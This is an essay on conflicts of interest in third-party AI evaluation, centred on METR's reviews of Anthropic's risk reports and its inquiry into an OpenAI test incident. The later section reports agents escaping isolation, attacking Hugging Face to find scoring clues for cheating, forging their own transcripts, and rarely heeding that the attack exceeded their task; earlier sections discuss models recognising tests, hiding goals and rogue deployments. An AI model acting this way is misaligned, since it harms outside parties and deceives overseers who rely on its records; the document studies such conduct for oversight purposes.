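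### If the client is an AI company

Losing one ordinary bond issuer has little effect on a rating agency, but structured products came from far fewer clients. In an SEC sample that Bolton and colleagues cite, 12 banks and other arrangers accounted for 80% of subprime mortgage deals. Their model predicts more inflated ratings for important clients. Consistent with this, Josephson and Shapiro cite evidence that among top-rated mortgage securities sold between 2004 and 2006, those from larger issuers lost more of their value than those from smaller ones.

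Frontier AI evaluation also depends on a few companies. Even for an evaluator that takes no fees, losing access to one company's models would be like losing a major client.

Other income encourages honesty in the worked example because exposed dishonesty would end that income, and the client can't take it away. Money from governments or donors who want accurate results could have the same effect on an AI evaluator. Selling a second service to the company being evaluated has the opposite effect, because the company can then stop paying for both. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* notes that rating agencies' income from other services remains a source of conflict. Apollo Research would face this problem if it sold its monitoring tools to companies whose models it tests.

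Reputation deters inflated ratings much less when they take longer to discover. In the example, investors discovered the inflated rating within a year. If discovery took four years longer, the expected loss would fall from $80 million to about $33 million, and inflating would become profitable once complex products supplied 16% of income instead of 40%. Unlike bond defaults, which are public, some of an AI evaluator's mistakes may never be discovered.

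Jeon and Lovo describe a model by Frenkel in which issuers know the quality of their own products and can therefore recognize a lax agency before investors do. The agency can build a private reputation for leniency with issuers while keeping its public reputation for accuracy. An AI company could likewise recognize a lenient evaluator immediately by comparing the report with its own test results.

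Companies can also shop among AI evaluators. If a company gives three evaluators access and features the most favourable report in its system card, readers get a biased picture even if all three are honest. The bias will be larger on questions where careful evaluators disagree, such as whether safeguards are adequate, than on questions such as how many tasks a model solved. Companies can do something similar on leaderboards by privately testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. If Leicht is right that companies sometimes benefit from frightening results about capabilities, they may seek out alarming reports as well as reassuring ones.

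When an evaluator publishes independently, as UK AISI does, the company can't choose which results appear, but the evaluator still risks losing its access. Xia's results suggest that a second evaluator with different funders could make the first more careful. This would work best for claims about the public version of a model, because reports on an earlier version, or on a model with its safeguards removed, would remain much harder to check.

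## How METR reported on Anthropic's risk reports and on programmers' productivity

METR takes no money from Anthropic, but some of its work depends on documents, answers and models that only Anthropic can provide. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in its *Updates*. A risk report gives the company's own argument about how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe, so METR always knew Anthropic's answer before reporting its own. In at least three of the five cases, Anthropic could have blocked publication of METR's review.

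### Agreement with reservations

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* assessed the risk that a model might act on its own, against its operators' wishes, in ways that later led to a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low, though not quite negligible, for the models it had deployed by summer 2025.

METR had about two months to examine the claim. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review and sample test data. Anthropic also answered written questions and let METR interview staff privately, although METR held only one such interview before publishing.

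Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the risk report.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 and 9, mostly because Anthropic had dealt with the others. METR still thought that the model might recognise when it was being tested, which would make the alignment tests less reassuring than Anthropic claimed. But METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, calling the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in the body, without giving a number for either.

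The next review, in March 2026, covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again saw the unredacted report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) repeats the worry about models recognising tests and adds that Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. METR marked itself "uncertain" about one of the company's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the tests.

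Even so, METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

### Sixteen employees

The May 2026 review concerned a different danger, that AI might automate research and development (R&D) and make AI or another hazardous field advance faster than people could control it. Anthropic judged the risk of such a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 to be very low.

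Opus 4.6 had already mastered most of the tests Anthropic used to measure how well its models work on their own, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the five who had given the more alarming answers and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

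METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* raises several objections to this survey. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1%. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use their answers to rule a danger level in or out. A table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

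METR also worried that the five employees might have felt pressure to give safer answers in a direct conversation. It had seen only summaries of these conversations, which gave it no reason to think the pressure was strong. But even a gentle follow-up could correct mistakes in only one direction, because Anthropic would not have contacted an employee who had misread the question and ticked "unlikely".

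The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had said no without prompting, as many as 17% of its researchers could have disagreed, at a 95% confidence level. METR also doubted that people can judge such things well, because its own experiments had shown how badly programmers estimate the effect of AI on their work.

Two objections would have applied even to a perfect survey. If AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up dramatically, so ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields without explaining why AI would automate it first.

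METR concluded that the risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the original report alone. But it agreed that the risk was very low because of evidence outside the report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do this kind of research, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated an important field.

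METR grades each issue in its review as minor, significant or critical, and the updated version lists four significant issues and no critical ones. METR calls an issue critical only if it is likely to change the key conclusion, so an evaluator that agrees with the conclusion for other reasons will hardly ever use the label. METR said that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have rated some of the issues critical if Anthropic couldn't supply it. The grades therefore show how much METR's disagreements affect the conclusion, and a reader who took them as grades of Anthropic's argument would think the argument stronger than METR did.

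The verdict was also limited to Opus 4.6 and weaker models. It left out Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had by then. The evidence from months of public use wouldn't exist for a new model, and a company most needs an outside opinion when its model is new.

### One review in two versions

METR published an original and an updated version of the May review. In the original, METR reported a significant issue with how Anthropic had presented its evidence. One of the five employees had never directly answered the main question, even in the follow-up, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR thought the company should have said that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer.

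In the updated version, METR says it had no issues with the presentation. It assumes that Anthropic will correct the count and add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements to the model's tools, so it dropped one significant and one minor issue. METR's verdict is the same in both versions.

The updated review therefore gave Anthropic credit for corrections it hadn't yet published. METR promised another update if the corrected report differed in a way that affected its opinion, and it recommended that readers use the original. A company could still quote only the more flattering version, but because both are public, anyone can see which criticisms METR withdrew and why. METR had done the same in March, when it withdrew two significant and six minor issues after Anthropic revised its report. For the 2025 review, it published only the final version and the number of issues in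 an earlier one.

Before the original May review, however, METR had sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. It finished both versions on 27 April. If METR softened anything during those weeks, neither version would show it.

### A factor of about two

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated R&D at "low", but with less confidence.

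METR reviewed the two ratings separately. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. They made minor changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, but kept their conclusions.

METR studied automated R&D in much more depth. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.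 The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

Whether the figure is slightly below or slightly above two matters because two is Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic will consider it met once overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason for the speedup.

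In August, Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the risk report, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

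METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This was the clearest disagreement with Anthropic in the series. METR published it about three weeks after Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team employee-like access.

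Anthropic may not have disliked the result. According to Brinsa, when its chief executive called for a slowdown in September, he named AI's growing role in building AI as his first concern. Cotra reports that the company had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic in November might have expected the company to welcome the answer "about two".

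Cotra works for METR but had no part in the project and hadn't seen the unredacted assessment. She concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, a stronger claim than METR's "plausible". Perhaps METR was being careful as an institution, or the redacted evidence made its team less sure than she was.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) simplifies the finding further. It says Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but leaves out that the finding was limited to well-defined tasks and that the estimates ranged widely.

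### Who decided what readers could see

In March and May 2026, Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's reviews and a right to redact them. METR described this as part of a pilot process and said it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions. A veto would have been awkward for Anthropic, because METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, and people would have noticed if none appeared.

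METR got different terms for its broader assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to METR's description, reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR might disclose, but no company had editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing else important to its conclusions.

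The terms did not prevent an uncomfortable finding. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

| METR publication | What companies could do before publication | What happened |
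|---|---|---|
| October 2025 review | Check for confidential information | No changes |
| March 2026 review | Redact or veto | METR reworded one minor point to reveal less |
| May 2026 review | Redact or veto | No redactions |
| Frontier Risk Report | Withhold non-public evidence, but not edit | METR noted the redactions that mattered |
| October 2026 review | Redact or veto | No redactions, minor changes after comments |
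| November 2026 assessment | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |

The last row covers METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

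Such a table shows readers how much they are missing but doesn't let them check the conclusion. Much of the redacted evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation, so two honest teams might have read it differently. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had argued in September that nobody can develop safety standards while everyone has to rely on opaque judgment.

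### Three readings of "very low"

In its May verdict, METR accepted the conclusion even though it called the evidence inadequate, which makes sense if METR was drawing on other evidence.

Suppose that METR started by giving Opus 4.6 a 10% chance of being able to automate research. A survey like Anthropic's, with its leading questions and follow-ups, might find no respondents who think the model can do this 95% of the time if it can't and 70% of the time if it can. That result would lower the chance only from 10% to about 8%. Months of public use without a credible report of automated research, together with METR's own tests, are much stronger evidence. If that record is 95% likely for an incapable model and 5% likely for a capable one, the chance falls to about 0.4%, compared with 0.6% without the survey. These numbers are invented to show how an honest evaluator can dismiss a company's evidence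 and still share its conclusion.

METR might also have been herding. It knew Anthropic's answer before it began, and in March and May it endorsed the company's wording. An evaluator worried about its reputation for skill has little to gain from being the only one to give a higher estimate of a risk that will probably never materialise. But METR could also have kept agreeing with Anthropic because Anthropic was right each time.

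The third possibility is that METR wanted to keep its access. One might expect an evaluator that hopes to be invited back to combine detailed criticism with a verdict the company can accept. The absence of redactions in May doesn't rule this out, because METR could have anticipated Anthropic's objections and left things out of its drafts. Still, METR published the sentence that Anthropic would probably have liked least, which said that the report did not support its conclusion. In November it also criticised Anthropic's public wording.

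The text of the May review fits honest updating best. METR named the outside evidence and stated what it would probably have concluded without it, which it had no need to do if it was only looking for a safe way to agree. That is an argument from the wording of one document, though, and a skilled writer could have produced the same wording for any of the three reasons. Better evidence would come from changing one part of the process at a time:

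| Change to the process | If METR updates honestly | If it herds | If it protects its access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the reviewers see the evidence without the company's conclusion | Similar verdicts, unless the conclusion adds information | Verdicts further from the company's | Similar verdicts |
| Half of the reviewers know the company will never see their verdict | Similar verdicts | Similar verdicts | Harsher verdicts |
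| The model has no record of public use | No agreement on evidence this weak | Agreement | Agreement |

The top row needs careful interpretation because Anthropic knows more about its models than METR does, so an honest reviewer who sees Anthropic's conclusion should move somewhat toward it. The error test could show whether reviewers move too far, but it would need many cases, each with a probability for an event that people can later observe. "Very low" is too vague to score, and even with a number, one uneventful year can't distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 3%.

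METR could make part of the comparison possible by writing down its own estimate before reading the company's conclusion, then publishing it beside its final estimate. Its first draft would also be useful, because if the verdict softened between the draft and publication without new evidence, that would be evidence against an honest change of mind.

### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

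Most of Anthropic's recorded responses to METR's reviews were changes to its risk reports. A change such as correcting the count in a survey makes a report more accurate but does not change the model.

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for responses that went further. Casper, Singh and their colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or company that might pose a credible safety hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk.

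They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179, or 86%. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company publicly attributed it to the finding. Governments took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some form, but only one case involved binding action.

The study measures only what outsiders can verify, so these figures don't show that companies ignored 86% of the serious findings. A company may fix a problem quietly to avoid embarrassment, or include the fix in its next model without mentioning the evaluator.

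But if a developer fixes a problem without announcing it, the evaluator has no effect to show its funders, which gives it more reason to seek press coverage. The Belfer researchers recommend formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up, modeled on oversight in medicine, energy and finance. These would create a record, so evaluators would get credit for findings that led to fixes, even when their reports were dull.

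### Programmers who were slower with AI

In July 2025, METR reported on a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 real tasks on projects they knew well. METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI tools for. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed that it had saved them 20%.

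This finding seemed to conflict with METR's other work, which had shown AI completing tasks that take people one to two hours and improving fast. Many METR researchers also believed that AI was advancing quickly and worried that humanity was unprepared for it. An evaluator committed to that view had a reason to play down the slowdown.

In a note on scientific communication published that August, METR explained how it chose the headline. It considered titling the main chart "Developers Overestimate Speedup", because the evidence for the overestimate was stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. The confidence interval for the slowdown came close to zero, but the developers' estimates were far outside it. METR also suspected that the slowdown wouldn't hold for other kinds of work or for later models.

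METR still chose "AI Slows Down Developers" as the core of the chart's title. It thought its views about AI might be wrong, in which case a headline chosen to fit them would mislead people. It had measured a real slowdown, and the conflict with its earlier work made the result more important to report. METR expected people to share the chart without the paper, so it put as much context as it could into the title and subtitle, including the developers' experience, the size of the projects and the numbers of developers and tasks.

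This is fairly good evidence that METR did not slant its reporting toward its own side, because it turned down a headline that was convenient, accurate and statistically stronger. It is weaker evidence against exaggeration, because METR picked the more surprising of two true headlines, as a group competing for attention would also have done. METR says it tries not to optimise for reach at the expense of accurate understanding, but the only account of why it chose this headline comes from METR itself.

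Whether the headline exaggerated depends on how readers took it. It accurately described what happened to these 16 people, but as an answer to whether AI slows programmers down, it left out what people had believed before the study. Suppose informed people had expected AI to make these developers 24% faster, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The finding would then deserve a weight of about 0.82, and the honest report would still be that AI slowed the developers down, but by about 11%.

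METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and reported on it the following February. This time, developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR considered the data unreliable because the chance of having to work without AI led a growing number of developers to refuse to take part or to hold tasks back. AI would probably have helped most with those tasks, so the true saving was probably larger.

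By November 2026 METR was attributing most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI. That assessment measured how quickly a company improved its models, while the 2025 study measured how long individual programmers took, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But in both the second experiment and the work at Anthropic, METR published results that weakened its own best-known finding.

### The time-horizon chart

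The slowdown seemed to contradict METR's earlier time-horizon chart. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half of the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years, and the chart became one of the most widely shared pictures of AI progress.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that we can learn almost nothing from the chart. Most of its tasks are neater than real work, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Solutions to about a third of the main set of tasks may be in the models' training data. The human times come from roughly three attempts per task. METR found the participants mostly through its staff's contacts and paid them by the hour. Only the fastest person on each task got a speed bonus, so the others may have earned more by working slowly.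 In one comparison, engineers who already knew the code were 5 to 18 times faster than METR's participants.

Defenders reply that the trend matters more than the level. If every human time is ten times too long, the line moves down but its slope stays the same. At one doubling every seven months, each milestone would come about 23 months later.

Witkin answers that the errors in the human times are probably uneven. Suppose that the times for one-minute tasks are right and those for five-hour tasks are ten times too long. Growth from one minute to five hours takes about 8.2 doublings, or 58 months at seven months each. With the corrected times, the models would have gone from one minute to only 30 minutes in those 58 months, so the doubling time would be nearly 12 months. He also points out that METR's published error bars leave out the uncertainty in the human times.

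Much of Witkin's evidence comes from METR's own papers and appendices. He objects more to METR's emphasis than to any concealment, because METR wrote about "the length of tasks AI agents can complete" in its public summaries without including the qualifications. METR did not comment on his article before publication. It had already said in its note on communication, however, that it wished it had been clearer about these limits in places such as its blog post, because many people took the result to cover all tasks.

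Nine months after the paper appeared, one of its main authors listed the chart's limitations on METR's website. He estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He noted a follow-up study that found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. A time horizon of five hours doesn't mean that people can hand over five-hour tasks, since some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. He also passed on a colleague's concern that the human times for most of the longer tasks are estimated rather than measured, which could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

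He still stood by the long-run slope, and by a forecast that in 2030 AI would be able to complete tasks that take people one working month. One reader of Witkin's article suggested settling the dispute by writing down predictions about where the trend would and wouldn't hold. The 2030 forecast can already serve as one such prediction. According to the *Progress Report*, by spring 2026 AI agents were completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, when the work was easy to check. The newest models had also become too capable for METR's tasks to measure well, as the title of The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* suggests. If the chart misled people about well-specified software tasks, it probably made progress look too slow. It still offers little guidance on messier work, where Witkin's criticism is strongest.

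## METR's inquiry into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, and charges of bias

METR's reviews of Anthropic dealt with catastrophes that hadn't happened. In August 2026 it reported on an attack that had.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could break into software. In its test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly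 looking for clues about how OpenAI would score them, so that they could cheat.

The agents didn't need the attack even to cheat, because they had already worked out how to generate the flags, and submitting them would have earned full marks. They didn't submit the flags because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts, but OpenAI hadn't set it up to do that.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR called for independent investigations of the most serious incidents of this kind, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On 29 July, METR agreed terms with OpenAI for such an investigation. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free credits for running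 OpenAI's models.

The inquiry covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. METR and OpenAI agreed to leave out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went and whether OpenAI's response was adequate. OpenAI also limited the inquiry to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the similar message boards that agents had used since May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR could therefore establish what the agents did but not how much OpenAI was to blame.

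OpenAI chose the first transcripts METR's team saw, about 80 and then 200 more. METR wrote in its first draft that it couldn't draw confident conclusions from them. On the second visit, the team traced a random sample of messages back to their senders and found that most of the senders' transcripts were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then collected nearly 1,200 transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. In the final set of about 1,300, METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that sent them.

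The team discovered only during the extra visit that agents had forged parts of their own transcripts, which showed one command when the agent had run another. METR found clear cases in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, all of them small tests. An evaluator with only the first 280 transcripts could have written an honest report that missed the forgeries.

METR also found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A few briefly considered alerting a human, but none tried to. The team saw only rare, weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people rather than from automated checks.

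Those last findings depend heavily on AI analysis. Three people couldn't read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise them. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. METR found cases where the model overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. METR warned that this could make the agents look more innocent or more impressive than they were. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but wasn't confident it would have noticed.

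OpenAI published its own account on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the attack began in earnest on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. METR's timeline is similar, but that is weak confirmation because both teams worked from data that OpenAI had collected, and METR's work had informed OpenAI's analysis.

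### A footnote about working relationships

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR's private version quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and in response METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone.

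METR says in a footnote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. It knew it might discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and it says "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive claims.

The footnote is direct evidence that concern for future access affected how METR handled a report, and evaluators rarely admit this so plainly. We can't tell from it which passages changed, or whether readers came away with a milder impression than the evidence supported. We could find out from the drafts, as we partly did from the two published versions of METR's May review of Anthropic. METR didn't have to write the footnote, and an evaluator that cared only about pleasing OpenAI would have left it out.

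Some readers blamed OpenAI. One, commenting on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, accused the company of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted outside investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board has in plane crash investigations. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the investigation a "third-party assessment of the model behavior", which fairly describes its scope.

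### Charges from two sides

One complaint about outside evaluators is that they are too close to the AI companies, which suggests they will be too gentle. Curi reported in September that critics also thought some evaluators, including individuals at METR, were too close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers. Many of the movement's donors treat catastrophe from AI as a leading concern, so ties to it suggest that an evaluator will be too alarmist.

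Curi also reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues at length that METR is captured. The article responds to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to give outside evaluators such as METR employee-like access. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for accountants.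 METR also has only about 35 employees, compared with Anthropic's thousands, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

Gyges rightly adds that free credits are worth money, and METR couldn't easily have done the OpenAI inquiry without them. But credits spent on analysing OpenAI's transcripts don't enrich METR as a fee would. They are closer to access, which a company can also withdraw. A central pool like the one that paid Gujarat's auditors could buy the credits instead.

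In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) combines the two charges and maps the ties between AI companies, effective altruist charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell. He isn't accusing individuals of bad intentions, and a map of ties can't show that anyone changed a finding. His test, taken from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less if METR published every detail of a conflict.

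Such donors can have conflicting interests. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, and that the next wave of its money depends on two AI companies' stock-market listings. A donor in that position gains financially if the companies prosper, but gives money because it thinks their products may be dangerous. We therefore can't infer which way a report would lean from who paid for it.

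METR's main reply is its rule against taking money from AI companies or their staff. METR writes in *Why donate?* that it can't accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". As worded, the rule doesn't mention investors or former employees. METR also promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. Its named supporters include the Pew, Packard and Sijbrandij foundations, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. They also include a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which Bak-Coleman counts as an effective altruist charity. Gyges says METR's latest funding included $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that Coefficient Giving had funded the programme. METR's list doesn't name RAND, though it ends with "many others".

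Avoiding people with ties to the companies would make it harder for METR to find the staff it needs. METR's founder, Barnes, writes that companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models, so METR needs staff who might otherwise work there and has to compete for them. Gyges also accuses METR of letting others present it as something like a regulator. But an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, quotes METR describing its tests as informal pilots and saying it had no formal arrangements for auditing.

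### A true warning can cost trust

Readers may suspect even an unbiased evaluator of bias. Stephen Morris analysed this problem in *Political Correctness* (2001). His opening example is a social scientist who concludes that an affirmative action policy won't work. She isn't racist, but a racist would say the same thing, so she may withhold her conclusion in order to be heard on other subjects later.

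Suppose half of all AI models are dangerous and an evaluator's findings are right 80% of the time. Readers think there is a 75% chance that the evaluator is fair and a 25% chance that it is an alarmist, which calls every model dangerous. The evaluator is in fact fair. It finds a model dangerous, says so, and turns out to be right. Readers now put the chance that it is fair at

(0.75 × 0.8) / (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1) = 71%.

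Even a correct warning lowers trust in the evaluator by four points, because an alarmist was certain to give that warning and a fair evaluator wasn't. If the model instead proves safe, trust falls to 38%. If the evaluator had said "safe", trust would have risen to 100%, even if the model later proved dangerous, because an alarmist never says "safe".

On average, the evaluator can expect 64% trust after an honest warning and 100% after a false reassurance. It may want that trust so that people will listen to its next warning. If today's warning is worth 1 unit of prevented harm and full trust next time is worth more than about 2.8, the evaluator would estimate that suppressing the warning does more good. Readers can work this out and will start to discount reassurance too. In Morris's full model, the first report carries no information if future decisions matter enough compared with the present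 one.

Morris's adviser is suspected of bias in only one direction. The same arithmetic applies to an evaluator that readers suspect of capture, meaning that it would call every model safe, and can be extended to one they suspect of either alarmism or capture. In each row below, readers start with 75% trust, and in the last row they split the other 25% evenly between alarmism and capture.

| What readers suspect | Average trust after an honest "dangerous" | Average trust after an honest "safe" | Direction of the pull |
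|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmism | 64% | 100% | Toward reassurance |
| Capture | 100% | 64% | Toward alarm |
| Both equally | 77% | 77% | Toward hedging |

When readers hold both suspicions, an evaluator that lied would average only 60% trust, so it has no reason to swap one verdict for the other. But suppose it can also say "unclear", which fair evaluators occasionally need to say and biased ones never do. That answer would earn it 100% trust, so critics who attack an evaluator from opposite sides might get vaguer reports from it. The advantage of saying "unclear" would shrink once biased evaluators learned to hedge too.

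METR's report on OpenAI contains many caveats. Honest caution should shrink as the evidence improves, whereas caution meant to protect a reputation may not. METR's caution looks honest, because as its data became more complete, it moved from a draft with no confident conclusions to precise counts of agents, messages and forged transcripts. But the inquiry was an easy case, because its terms excluded the verdicts on OpenAI that critics from either side would have attacked. METR's later verdict that Anthropic's models had "plausibly" crossed a threshold is harder to classify, because readers can't see most of the evidence.

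### When nobody hires the honest expert

In Morris's example, readers eventually learn whether the model was dangerous. In *Bad Reputation* (2003), Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki consider what happens if they don't. They describe a mechanic whose customers know that some mechanics replace every engine. When a car needs a new engine, an honest mechanic is tempted to do a tune-up instead, to show that he isn't one of them. Customers expect this and stay away.

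Now suppose that a series of agencies each need advice on one AI model, and half of the models should be held back. Good advice is worth 1 to an agency and bad advice is worth −2. As before, there is a 75% chance that the evaluator is fair. Otherwise it always says "hold back", which is right half the time and so is worth −0.5 to the agency on average. Agencies can see an evaluator's past verdicts but never learn whether they were correct. If a fair evaluator reports honestly, an agency should hire the evaluator when it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the evaluator is fair.

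A fair evaluator says "hold back" half as often as a biased one, so each such verdict halves the odds that the evaluator is fair. Over three of these verdicts, trust in it falls from 75% to 60%, 43% and then 27%, after which nobody hires it again. One fair evaluator in eight would go out of business because its first three models were all dangerous.

An evaluator that has said "hold back" twice can stay in business by telling the third agency "release", whatever it finds. The third agency can foresee this, and because advice that doesn't depend on the finding is right only half the time, it doesn't hire the evaluator. The evaluator's business therefore ends after two "hold back" verdicts, which gives it the same reason to mislead the second agency, so that agency doesn't hire it either. The same reasoning applies to the first agency, so no agency hires the evaluator, even though it is probably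 fair and would like to be honest.

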